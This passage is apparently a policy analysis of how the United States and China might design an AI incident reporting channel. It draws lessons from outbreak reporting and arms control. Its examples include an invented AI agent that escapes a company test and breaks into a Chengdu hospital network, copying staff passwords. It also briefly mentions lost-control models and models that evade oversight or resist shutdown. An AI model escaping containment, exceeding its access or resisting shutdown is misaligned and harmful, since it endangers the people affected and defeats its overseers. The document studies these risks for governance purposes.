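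The harm a state risks by reporting also depends on how other governments respond. Worsnop (2017) argues in *Provoking Barriers* that states have reason to hide outbreaks because others cannot credibly promise not to impose excessive restrictions once they know. Similarly, a rival can promise not to use an AI incident report as grounds for sanctions, but the reporting state has little reason to believe this if the rival's leaders will face pressure to break the promise soon after the report.

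### Meningitis reports in Africa

Meningitis reporting is a rare test of this reasoning because both the risks and the benefits of reporting changed at known dates. In 1987 a large outbreak spread through the Hajj, the Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca. Saudi Arabia then required pilgrims to have a vaccine that cost $55, more than many of them could afford. Its officials reportedly concentrated on travellers from countries where the disease was common, so governments that reported cases risked trouble for their pilgrims. The incentive reversed in 1996, when a new international programme began supplying subsidized vaccine to countries that could show an epidemic, which meant they had to report it.

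*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) compared the reports that 54 African countries sent to WHO before and after these changes. Under the Saudi rule, an additional 5 percent of the countries stopped reporting any meningitis cases each year. After the vaccine programme started, about 6 percent more reported each year. Neither policy concerned measles, and measles reports showed no significant break at either date.

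The pattern across countries fits the model too. Reporting fell sharply outside the "meningitis belt", a group of 21 countries with a history of outbreaks, and much less inside it. A country in the belt that suddenly claimed to have no cases would not have fooled the Saudi authorities, so it had little to gain by staying silent.

The evidence that rewards increased reporting is stronger than the evidence that burdens reduced it. When the researchers used measles reports to adjust for general trends, the fall under the Saudi rule shrank to 3.4 percentage points a year and was only weakly significant, while the rise under the vaccine programme stayed at 6.6 points and was clearly significant. WHO also introduced a standard reporting method around when the programme began, which could explain part of the rise. But Laxminarayan and colleagues would have expected better procedures to help the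 belt countries most, and the rise was larger elsewhere.

The threat of sanctions can discourage reporting or encourage it. *Incentives for reporting infectious disease outbreaks* models the decision as a game between a government with imperfect evidence of an outbreak and other countries that suspect one, and concludes that not all sanctions discourage reporting. If other countries close their borders on suspicion alone, for instance, a government that stays silent is harmed anyway and has less to lose by reporting. To apply this to AI, rival states would have to respond to an unexplained intrusion almost as harshly as to an admitted one. That might encourage reports, but it would also punish governments that knew nothing about the intrusion.

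### Honest mistakes and easy promises

Legal scholars and political scientists have long argued about why states keep agreements that nobody enforces. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue that deliberate violations are uncommon. Governments mostly sign treaties that suit them, and their officials then follow the rules as a matter of routine. Officials don't have time to reconsider every obligation, and anyone who proposes an open breach has to persuade others in the government. Apparent violations usually result from unclear wording, a lack of capacity, or the time that large social and economic changes take.

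Launch notices fit this account very well. Staff at a permanent office send a short form before each launch, and Russia's office kept sending them after the country's leaders had suspended a much larger treaty. Lack of capacity also explains a good deal of late outbreak reporting. *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* reports that field epidemiologists described shortages of staff and diagnostic equipment as major obstacles, though they also mentioned political and bureaucratic ones. The AI counterpart is a government that doesn't report an incident because the company involved hasn't told it about the incident.

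Chayes and Chayes explain that negotiators often leave a term vague when they cannot agree on anything more exact, so that each side can read it in its own way. This is roughly what happened to the nuclear threshold in Vienna. Greater detail brings a different problem, because a rule that lists some things seems to exclude the rest. The India–Pakistan agreement on ballistic missile tests, for example, seemed to exclude cruise missiles.

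Vague wording also lets a government test how much the other side will tolerate. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed certain radars only "on the periphery" of each country's territory. The Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, and the United States did not react. The Soviet Union then built one at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. Some observers thought the earlier American silence had encouraged it to do so. The first few small AI incidents that go unreported could set the threshold for reporting in the same way, whatever the two governments had intended.

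The weakness of this theory is that it assumes states tend to comply. Chayes and Chayes acknowledge that nobody can measure how often states comply in general, and they adopt the assumption because it is useful for studying how to improve treaties. Some of the worst cases of silence were plainly deliberate and had nothing to do with confusion over definitions, as when Soviet officials blamed the Sverdlovsk deaths on bad meat.

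Downs, Rocke and Barsoom object in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996) that a good compliance record may only mean that states promised very little. They imagine a school board member who cuts an orchestra's rehearsals, hears no more wrong notes at its concerts than before, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestra may have switched to easier music. A fair test has to consider an agreement's depth, which they define as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway.

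In one example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent. If one cheats on an agreement to cut them, it gains until the other punishes it by raising tariffs again. Two periods of punishment are enough to protect a cut of 5 percent. Bigger cuts make cheating more tempting, so they need longer punishment, and even permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. Actual treaties seem to follow this pattern. SALT II, an American-Soviet agreement on long-range nuclear weapons, let the total number of weapons rise by 50 to 70 percent. When world trade rules became much more demanding in the 1990s, governments also strengthened the penalties for breaking them.

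Most of the successes in the table look fairly shallow by this standard. Telling a rival about a missile test that its satellites would see anyway requires little change in behaviour. The 2015 promise on trade secrets required a bigger change, but its results were partial and may have lasted only as long as China wanted something from the United States.

The 1972 naval agreement is harder to dismiss, because it required crews to stop doing things their commanders found useful, and incidents seem to have fallen even though it had no penalty clause. But either navy could have retaliated within hours by harassing the other again. Downs and colleagues count this kind of retaliation as enforcement even if no treaty mentions it. Retaliation would be a weaker form of enforcement in an AI channel, since the obvious response to a missing notice is to stop sending notices, which also hurts the side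 that retaliates.

A duty to report AI incidents could be shallow or deep, depending on the incident. Explaining an AI agent that a foreign hospital has already found is a shallow duty. Telling a rival that a model got out of control inside a laboratory, when nobody abroad would otherwise have known, is about the deepest duty to notify there could be. Years of punctual reports of the first kind would be poor evidence that a government would make a report of the second kind.

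Broader evidence gives some support to the sceptics. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral et al., 2022) reviewed 224 studies and found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Enforcement was the only design feature that seemed able to improve results in fields such as the environment and human rights. But the review also found that successful treaties worked mainly through social pressure and shared norms, which is closer to what Chayes and Chayes would expect. Most treaties also require much more than a telephone call, so they are only loosely comparable to an incident channel.

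### Reports that reassure and expose

Governments may also stay silent because an honest report would reveal too much. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) examines why states don't limit their weapons more often, given how much money both sides would save. The usual explanation is fear of cheating. Inspectors could detect cheating, but they would also see where a base is vulnerable. An agreement has to allow enough access to prove compliance without making the inspected side easier to attack, and sometimes no level of access meets both conditions.

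In the 1990s, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections although it no longer had much to hide, because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Outsiders took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. During the Cold War, most arms control agreements covered weapons that each side could count for itself with satellites and spies.

Coe and Vaynman treat voluntary reports as another form of access, and warn that a reader may infer what the sender meant to leave out. This explains several entries in the table. Launch notices and reports of naval incidents reveal little beyond what the other side's satellites and crews see for themselves. But a full account of the Nyonoksa explosion would have revealed how a secret missile worked, and a list of an intruder's movements reveals what the victim can detect. The theory does not explain India's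 case, because India could have said "it was ours and it was an accident" without revealing anything important.

In their model, the watching side may miss real weapons but never detects ones that don't exist. With AI, however, an innocent accident can look exactly like an attack, so a government that keeps its secrets may also leave a false accusation uncorrected.

Scholars disagree about how well unaided monitoring works. Coe and Vaynman say that espionage could reliably verify the interwar limits on battleships and other large warships. According to Downs and colleagues, Japan's cruiser Atago was 20 percent heavier than announced, two American carriers were well over their limit, and the United States missed most of the Japanese violations. Both accounts could be right, since counting large ships is easier than weighing them. Similarly, an outsider might notice that an AI agent has entered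 a network but misjudge how much it took.

Victims who report breaches can reduce the need for intrusive monitoring. Dai (2011), in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, argues that who detects a breach depends partly on whether it has victims and whether their government shares their interests. A hospital with an intruder in its network has good reason to complain, and its government will usually take its side. A laboratory accident may have no victims yet, so there may be nobody to complain in the cases where complaints would help most.

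### What silence conveys

A government that hears nothing from its rival about an alarming AI incident still has to draw some conclusion. Suppose that of 100 such incidents, 20 are attacks, which the rival never reports, and 80 are accidents. The more of its accidents the rival normally reports, the more suspicious its silence looks.

| Out of 100 alarming incidents | Rival reports 90% of accidents | Rival reports 30% of accidents |
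|---|---|---|
| Attacks, all silent | 20 | 20 |
| Accidents with a report | 72 | 24 |
| Accidents without a report | 8 | 56 |
| Chance that a silent incident is an attack | 20 of 28, or 71% | 20 of 76, or 26% |

Silence hardly changes the original 20 percent estimate of an attack if the rival rarely reports anything, but raises it sharply if the rival nearly always reports. These figures depend on the invented share of attacks. If only 5 of the 100 incidents were attacks, silence from the reliable reporter would still raise the chance from 5 percent to about a third.

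This would be useful if both governments agreed on what to report. Suppose they don't, and the rival thinks half of its accidents are too minor to mention. It reports 36 of the other 40, leaving 44 accidents unreported. The true chance that an unreported incident is an attack is now 20 in 64, or 31 percent. But the receiving government, which believes all 80 accidents should be reported and remembers the rival's reliable reporting, still puts it at 71 percent. It may retaliate because of a misunderstanding about the threshold. More reliable reporting without a clearer threshold could therefore make some incidents more dangerous.

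When a government doesn't know about an accident, the effect is the same as when the two states disagree about the reporting threshold. If Washington learns of only half its companies' accidents in time to report them, Beijing hears nothing about the rest, and the numbers are the same as before.

Economists have studied a similar problem with sellers who know the quality of their goods. If buyers know that a seller has tested a product and could prove the result, they assume the worst when the seller says nothing, so even sellers of mediocre products do better by disclosing. Buyers can't safely make that assumption when some sellers have no information and can't prove that they have none. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* explains that sellers with bad news can then pass for uninformed ones. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example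 of a seller whose tests are sometimes inconclusive, so buyers can't tell whether it is withholding a bad result or an unclear one.

A government that carried out an attack can stay silent and look like one whose companies have told it nothing. If developers had a stronger duty to report incidents to their own governments, fewer governments would be silent out of ignorance, so silence would be stronger evidence of involvement. A prompt reply of "we don't know yet" helps a little because it shows that someone read the message, but an attacker can send the same reply.

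### When to believe a notice

The example has so far assumed that attackers send no notice, but an attacker might prefer to claim that its operation was an accident. If half of them do, and the rival reports 90 percent of its accidents, the receiving government gets 10 false notices and 72 true ones out of 100 incidents. A notice then lowers the chance of an attack from 20 percent to about 12 percent, which is still reassuring, but only moderately.

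If a rival reports only 30 percent of its accidents, it sends 24 true notices and the same 10 false ones, so 29 percent of its notices conceal an attack. An accident notice should then make the receiver more suspicious than it was before the notice arrived. Whether the receiver believes a notice about a serious incident may therefore depend on how many notices about minor ones the sender has sent over the years.

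Economists call a claim cheap talk when the sender can make it without expense or penalty and nobody can check it. If one side's gain is always the other's loss, the receiver should ignore such a claim. But it can carry information when the two sides want partly the same thing, as the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (2024) point out. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) shows that the sender then speaks in broad categories rather than exact values, and that in the most informative case the receiver learns more as the two sides' preferences become more alike.

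For an invented example, suppose incident severity is spread evenly from 0 to 100. The receiver wants to respond in proportion, while the sender always wants a response 10 points milder. An exact figure isn't credible, because the receiver knows the sender would understate it. The sender can credibly report at most two categories, "minor" for anything up to 70, which gets a response of 35, and "serious" for anything higher, which gets 85. At exactly 70, the sender wants a response of 60, which is equally far from 35 and 85, so it gains nothing by switching categories. If the sender wanted a response only 2 points milder, it could credibly report up to five categories. At 25 points or more, no report would be informative. Between rivals, the detailed severity scales in national laws might therefore shrink to one or two usable levels, unless the sender attaches something the receiver can check.

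Reputation can also make cheap talk more credible. *The Might of the Pen* (2003) argues that states that have been honest can communicate in a dispute, and that a state caught bluffing finds this harder for some time. A government with a good record therefore has something to lose by sending a false notice, but the loss may come too late to deter it. For example, thirteen years passed between the Sverdlovsk accident and Yeltsin's admission.

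Reports are better when they contain facts the receiver can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes two extremes in the economic literature, one in which senders can withhold information but can't lie and another in which they can lie freely. A notice about an AI agent combines the two, because the victim can check only some of its statements. In the imaginary break-in at a Chinese portal, the victim can check the entry times and file names but not the claim that nobody ordered the intrusion.

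Help with containment is more direct evidence of intent, because an attacker that gives it could lose its own operation. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) applies this logic to a larger problem. A state that may soon gain a decisive advantage from AI wants to convince a rival beforehand that it won't exploit that advantage, so that the rival doesn't attack first out of fear. In the paper's model, the state's signal affects how much it would later gain by exploiting the advantage. The equivalent in an incident notice is a working method for shutting the agent down.

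Suppose that only one of the ten lying attackers would hand over a shutdown method, and that 54 of the 72 honest senders have one to give. Then one in 55 notices that include a method, or about 2 percent, conceals an attack. The notices without a method come from 18 honest governments and nine attackers, so a third of them are false. If receivers come to expect a shutdown method with the first message, a government that reports an accident it has only just heard about, before it has a method, will look guilty.

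A shutdown method shared in the first hour is also much stronger evidence than the same method shared a week later. By then, an attacker may have already copied what it wanted and would lose nothing by sharing the method, whereas sharing it earlier means giving up whatever the agent could still take.

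## Proposed designs for an AI incident channel

Most designers of proposed AI incident channels between the United States and China leave out penalties and expect shared definitions to come later, if at all. Castro (2025), in *China US can compete and cooperate on AI*, argues that the two countries can report incidents to each other without common laws or matching regulations. The designers disagree more about which events the channel should cover and who should run it.

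### The main proposals

Ruhl's 2024 proposal, one of the broadest, would give the two governments a hotline for both civilian and military AI, or at least an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents on their existing hotlines. Ruhl also suggests an "AI Incidents Measures Agreement", based on the American-Soviet accidents agreement of 1971, which could require advance notice of major training runs and of new military systems that use AI. These events are planned, like missile launches, so a government would know when to send a notice. But a missing notice would be harder to notice than for a missile launch, because satellites can detect a launch but not what a data centre is computing.

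Elmgren and Koh propose a narrower, voluntary channel that would carry technical facts and leave arguments about blame, intelligence and AI policy to other forums. Civilian agencies would run it, because governments often cut military contacts during a dispute. One option is for the US State Department and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to work with China's foreign ministry and internet regulator. Regular non-emergency messages would keep the staff in practice. China might demand concessions for taking part, and Elmgren and Koh think the best protection against this is for both governments to see the channel as useful to themselves.

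In September 2026, Godek and Elmgren proposed a standing AI Risk and Incident Dialogue with four functions: notification, shared definitions, routine exchange of information and review after incidents. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists. The governments would introduce the dialogue in phases. Delaying notification until the definitions are finished would be a mistake, since the UN's cyber talks never produced shared terms.

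Another September proposal, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), calls for an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns. The think tank also wants the two governments to define a "genuine security threat" narrowly at first and widen the definition later. The phrase comes from a Chinese state television post that called for distinguishing such threats from mere technological competition. Under the proposal, a threat that met the definition would call for steps to slow AI development. The definition would therefore be a poor threshold for reporting incidents, because a government would risk a slowdown every time it reported an accident. The think tank lists the phone and the definition as separate goals, and officials would do well to keep them separate.

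The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, approaches the problem through national regulation. Its *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises a discussion among 36 experts from 12 countries in London in December 2025. The experts disagreed about whether the definition of an incident should include near misses, deliberate misuse and gradual harms such as job losses. The recommendations, which not everyone agreed with, favour a broad definition with duties that increase with severity. Companies would have to report severe incidents and could choose to report near misses. National systems would need to work together without being identical.

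The Future Society's proposal addresses enforcement more seriously than the others do. The organization warns that reporting rules without enforcement only document incidents faster, but also that the threat of punishment discourages disclosure. It proposes having national regulators enforce the rules. This could help the US and Chinese governments learn more about their own companies, but neither country's regulators could penalize the other's government.

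Some members of Congress want firmer commitments. A bill from Representatives Sam Liccardo and Kevin Kiley would direct the administration to negotiate binding, verifiable safeguards with China, including incident reporting and a hotline, according to IANS's *US bill seeks AI safety pact with China*. Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed a secure channel for major malfunctions and loss of control as part of a plan for mandatory safety standards, according to IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China*.

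| Proposal | What it does about definitions | What it does about enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Ruhl | Leaves "incident" undefined | Nothing |
| Elmgren and Koh | Offers a working definition based on urgent, large-scale danger | Nothing, because the channel is voluntary |
| Godek and Elmgren | Has the governments develop definitions together | Consultation and review after incidents |
| Center for American Progress | Starts with a narrow definition and widens it | Nothing for failing to notify |
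| The Future Society | Prefers broad national definitions that work together | National regulators enforce duties on companies |
| Liccardo and Kiley | Lists subjects such as loss of control and major cyber dangers | Seeks binding commitments and verification |

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose that experts exchange technical best practices without negotiated commitments. Bill Bishop's *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, written with the help of an AI model, includes incident notification in a much larger agenda, with quarterly meetings in a neutral country.

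Some evidence supports setting modest goals. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked seven former US officials with experience of talks with China to rate twelve possible topics for an AI safety dialogue. They thought progress was more likely than not on only two, nuclear risk and using AI to fix flaws in open-source software. Six people involved in unofficial talks were more hopeful about nearly every topic. Kimmel found most of the participants through personal contacts, so the poll shows little more than a difference in outlook between two small groups.

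### Which events should trigger a notice

Three specialists suggested triggers to VOA after the September summit. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, proposed unauthorised access by an autonomous agent to websites or other internet resources in either country. This would cover a break-in like the one at the Medicare portal, but also an agent guessing the password of a small shop's website, so the governments might want to limit the trigger to hospitals, banks, power companies and public agencies.

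Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack by AI that shuts down a hospital. Using such harm as the trigger would produce far fewer notices, but many would arrive too late to prevent it. The two triggers could work together if Triolo's prompted a message between duty officers and Chan's prompted a call to ministers.

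Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. The distinction would help officials decide how to respond, but they often can't tell which has happened when the first message has to go out. Sisson also suggested that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both countries' leaders. This is easier to apply in a hurry, because officials may know which system an agent has entered long before they know why.

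Triolo thinks domestic reporting has to come first. Both governments would need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents, and could then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, also see the lack of information from companies as the most urgent problem. They note that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, and that the main federal testing centre has a budget of only $15 million a year, against almost $90 million for its British counterpart. In China, many of the best technical experts work at institutes that cannot demand a company's internal records. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* adds that no single American institution is clearly responsible for evaluating models or for diplomacy with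 China.

A federal reporting law might be too slow to help. Lee and Hedlin report that the AI Incident Reporting Act has stalled in Congress. According to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, the bill would cover stolen weights and models that try to evade oversight or resist shutdown, and would let companies send an incomplete first report. But companies would have seven days to send it, and a foreign hospital would probably have reached its own conclusions about an intruder by then.

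Elmgren and Koh would not wait for domestic reporting laws. One way to reconcile this with Triolo's view is to start the deadline when the government learns of an incident, so that it could keep its promise even if a company had told it late. But officials could then avoid the duty by taking care not to find out, so domestic reporting would still have to follow.

### Four ways to proceed without a full definition

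Kimmel warns that an agreement means little if the two countries define its terms differently. Xi's call for "secure and controllable" AI, for example, may refer to protecting users or to protecting China's own technology from foreign threats. The governments can reduce this problem by agreeing on specific events, questions, forms or past cases instead of a general definition.

An always-notify list, like the one in the health regulations, might begin with these events:

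- an AI agent run from one country has entered a hospital, bank, power company or public agency in the other without permission
- someone outside the developer has copied the weights of a model that can carry out serious cyberattacks
- a developer has lost track of a running copy of an AI agent and cannot stop it.

The last entry does not use the phrase "loss of control" because, as the Center for American Progress notes, Chinese specialists define it in many ways. Even with these entries, states could still disagree about what counts as a serious cyberattack. A list also omits dangers nobody has thought of, as the old health regulations omitted SARS, so it needs a broader voluntary clause for everything else.

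A channel could instead give each government the right to ask about any event that worried it, and require the other to reply by a deadline, even if only to say that it didn't know. The governments wouldn't need a shared definition of an incident, because the one asking would decide what to ask about. The Vienna Document, a set of confidence-building measures among the OSCE's members, lets a government ask another about unusual military activity and expect a reply within 48 hours. Ukraine used this right in February 2022 to ask Russia about the troops near its border. Russia did not answer in time, and Ukraine called for a meeting of all the members. The procedure did not stop the invasion, but it let other governments see that Russia had failed to reply.

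For AI incidents, 48 hours is too long to wait, and a first reply within two or three hours would be more useful. Each question would reveal what the asker had noticed. A hostile government could also send dozens of questions to keep the other side's experts busy, so the agreement might need a monthly limit on urgent questions.

Governments could also agree on a common message format while keeping their own thresholds for reporting. In 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from the G20 and other economies, published the Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE). Banks that operate in several countries often have to report the same computer failure to several regulators in different formats. FIRE gives them a common set of fields and a standard data format, while each regulator decides which incidents they must report and how soon. American and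 Chinese authorities both belong to the board, so they have some experience of this approach, although adoption of FIRE is voluntary.

AI regulators are also moving toward a common reporting format. The European Commission consulted on a standard template for serious AI incidents in late 2025, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). Elmgren and Koh suggest building an American-Chinese template from the OECD's reporting framework and existing AI incident databases. A field identifying the national rule that prompted each notice would help, because each side would gradually learn the other's reporting threshold. But FIRE carries reports from companies to regulators that can compel them to report. A common form would make messages between rival states easier to read, but it would not compel either state to send them.

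Regular review of past events, as under the 1972 naval agreement, could build a definition of a reportable incident case by case. Before each meeting, the two delegations would receive the same ten public incidents and separately write down whether they would have expected a notice of each. They would then compare answers and record the cases on which they agreed. The Center for American Progress suggested opening the September talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face intrusion, which would be an obvious first case. *Incident reporting*, a short policy memo, proposes that developers from both countries review the reports together. The developers have the right expertise, but they would be judging their competitors, so officials should probably have the final say.

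This method is slow and depends on meetings that China or the United States may suspend. But it could start quickly, because the two governments could discuss the many cases from the summer of 2026 without admitting anything new.

### A sample first notice

Suppose an American company's test agent has entered a hospital network in Chengdu. An American duty officer could send the following notice soon after hearing from the company. All the details are invented.

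| Field | What the notice says | What the sender holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Message | First notice, 04:20 UTC. Next update by 08:00, even if we have nothing new. | Nothing |
| Event | An AI agent run from the United States entered a hospital network in Chengdu without permission. | The model's name and full abilities |
| Time | First entry 01:50 UTC. Last known activity 03:35. | How the company noticed |
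| Affected system | Server at 203.0.113.24. We do not know whether the agent entered others. | Nothing, because the hospital needs this to find the agent |
| Source | The agent connected from 198.51.100.7. | The layout of the company's own network |
| Operator | A private company. We are checking whether any government agency was involved. | The company's name, for now |
| Suspected cause | Unknown. The company believes the agent escaped from a test. | How it got out |
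| Basis | The company's logs, which we have not yet checked. | The logs themselves |
| Effects | The agent copied 14 staff passwords and created a file called notes_7.txt. | The passwords |
| Status | The company stopped all the copies it knows of at 03:35. Others may be running. | The company's internal controls |
| Advice | Disconnect the server, replace staff passwords and block the source address. | The software flaw the agent used |
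| Request | Please confirm receipt within one hour and keep all logs for 90 days. | Nothing |
| Handling | You may share this with hospitals and network operators. Please do not publish it for 24 hours. | Nothing |
| Contact | Duty officer's name, telephone number and secure email address. | Nothing |

The notice includes the times and the file name so that Chinese analysts can check them. Its line about government agencies is cautious because correcting a hasty denial later would make the whole notice look dishonest.

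The notice leaves out the software flaw. The advice to disconnect a particular server hints at where the flaw is, but the hospital may learn as much from its own logs. If the company finds a way to shut down any remaining copies, the next update should describe it in words, because the hospital would be foolish to run a program sent by a rival government.

The two governments could agree in advance on translations of the field names and of standard answers such as "unknown", so that these would mean the same thing in both languages. An interpreter would then have only a few free-text sentences to translate under pressure.

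American law could limit what officials report through the channel. The Liccardo-Kiley bill would bar participants in its technical exchanges from sharing proprietary information, material that could help with distillation, or sensitive cybersecurity and national security information. If lawyers applied a similar rule to emergency notices, an official might hesitate to send even the source address. Triolo told VOA that the channel's survival in tense periods would depend on how it protected sensitive information. A list of fields that officials may always send would protect that information better than a general ban, and would be quicker to apply in an emergency.

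### Hard cases

The four methods have different weaknesses, which become clearer when a government has something to hide or doesn't know who is responsible.

| Case | Always-notify list | Right to ask | Common form | Regular review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state due to receive the notice stole the weights | Tells the thief that someone noticed | The thief denies it | Helps little | May turn into accusations |
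| A laboratory loses control of a model, with no effects outside | Covers it, but outsiders can't check | Nobody abroad knows to ask | Helps only if the sender's rules require a notice | Works only if someone discloses it |
| A military AI system kills someone | Governments may refuse to list it | Works if the other military answers | Secrecy leaves fields empty | Possible in military talks |
| Criminals run an open-weight model | Leaves it unclear who must report | Useful for learning how the model behaves | Works for whoever detects it | Works well |
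| A government disguises an attack as an accident | Cannot prevent it | May produce another lie | Supplies facts to check | May expose the lie later |

Theft of model weights is hard to report because the first suspect may be the government receiving the notice. Elmgren and Koh would handle clearly adversarial incidents outside the channel once a victim had attributed them to a state. That is sensible, but a developer may know within hours that its weights were stolen and need months to find out who took them. If a government was responsible, learning that the theft had been discovered could help it hide its tracks. A description of the model's capabilities would reveal less, since that government already has the model. A reasonable rule would let the victim collect evidence and fix the security flaw before sending a short warning. Defenders of a strict list could reply that if criminals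 took the weights, any delay gives them time to use them. That objection holds for a model that can do immediate damage, where a prompt warning is probably worth the lost evidence.

Nearly every design fails to handle the laboratory accident. Neither Triolo's trigger nor Chan's would cover it. An always-notify list could, but under the reporting model, a government that expects never to be caught has little reason to comply. The Future Society's approach would work from inside the country. It recommends that developers of the most powerful systems document their internal use and make the records available to regulators in confidence, and that the law protect employees who report hazards. It also suggests that trusted intermediaries remove companies' names and share the lessons. A foreign government might then learn months later that a common safeguard had failed, without learning which laboratory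 was involved. That would be useful for prevention but would not help if the model was still loose.

Other states may not believe a notice about an incident involving a military system. DefenseScoop (2024) describes an exercise at unofficial American-Chinese talks in which one side's weapon hit the other's plane and killed the pilot. The players had to show that an algorithm had made a mistake. They soon recognized that, with relations so tense, nobody would believe either side's claim that it was an accident.

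Elmgren and Koh's civilian channel would not cover military incidents. Godek and Elmgren would adapt existing defence channels for military AI in the physical world, and include military cybersecurity in the new dialogue. Ruhl would cover military systems directly, and gives the example of an American drone that loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea. A call made while the drone was still flying would be more believable than one made after it had hit something, and the Chinese military could respond by keeping its distance. Ruhl accepts that China has ignored such calls before, and sees this as a reason to practise using hotlines. Practice may help officers who don't know the procedure, but it will not help if their leaders have told them not to answer.

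Open-weight models make it unclear who should send the notice. Anyone can download and run them, and Lee and Hedlin point out that developers then know much less about how people use their systems. If a gang in a third country used a Chinese open-weight model against an American hospital, neither the Chinese government nor the developer might know. In that case, a rule requiring the developer's government to report the incident would fail even if both acted in good faith.

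Whoever detects the agent could send the notice instead. Ruhl imagines China calling the United States about a dangerous system at a laboratory in a third country, and the same approach would work for a criminal's copy of a public model. The developer's government could still help by explaining how the model behaves and how to detect it. MacCarthy and Schonander reasonably want to keep policy on open models out of the talks, because a conversation about stopping one agent could easily become an argument about whether China should publish its models at all. But the channel would need to allow questions about a particular open model during an emergency.

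A false notice is the hardest case for a voluntary channel. An attacker could fill in the sample form accurately but lie about the operator and the cause. Elmgren and Koh could reply that their channel is for sharing technical facts, not assigning blame. The hospital can block the source address and replace its passwords without trusting the explanation, so the warning keeps much of its value even if the reassurance is false. But the hospital has to check the advice first, because an attacker could use a notice to persuade it to disconnect the server keeping the intruder out.
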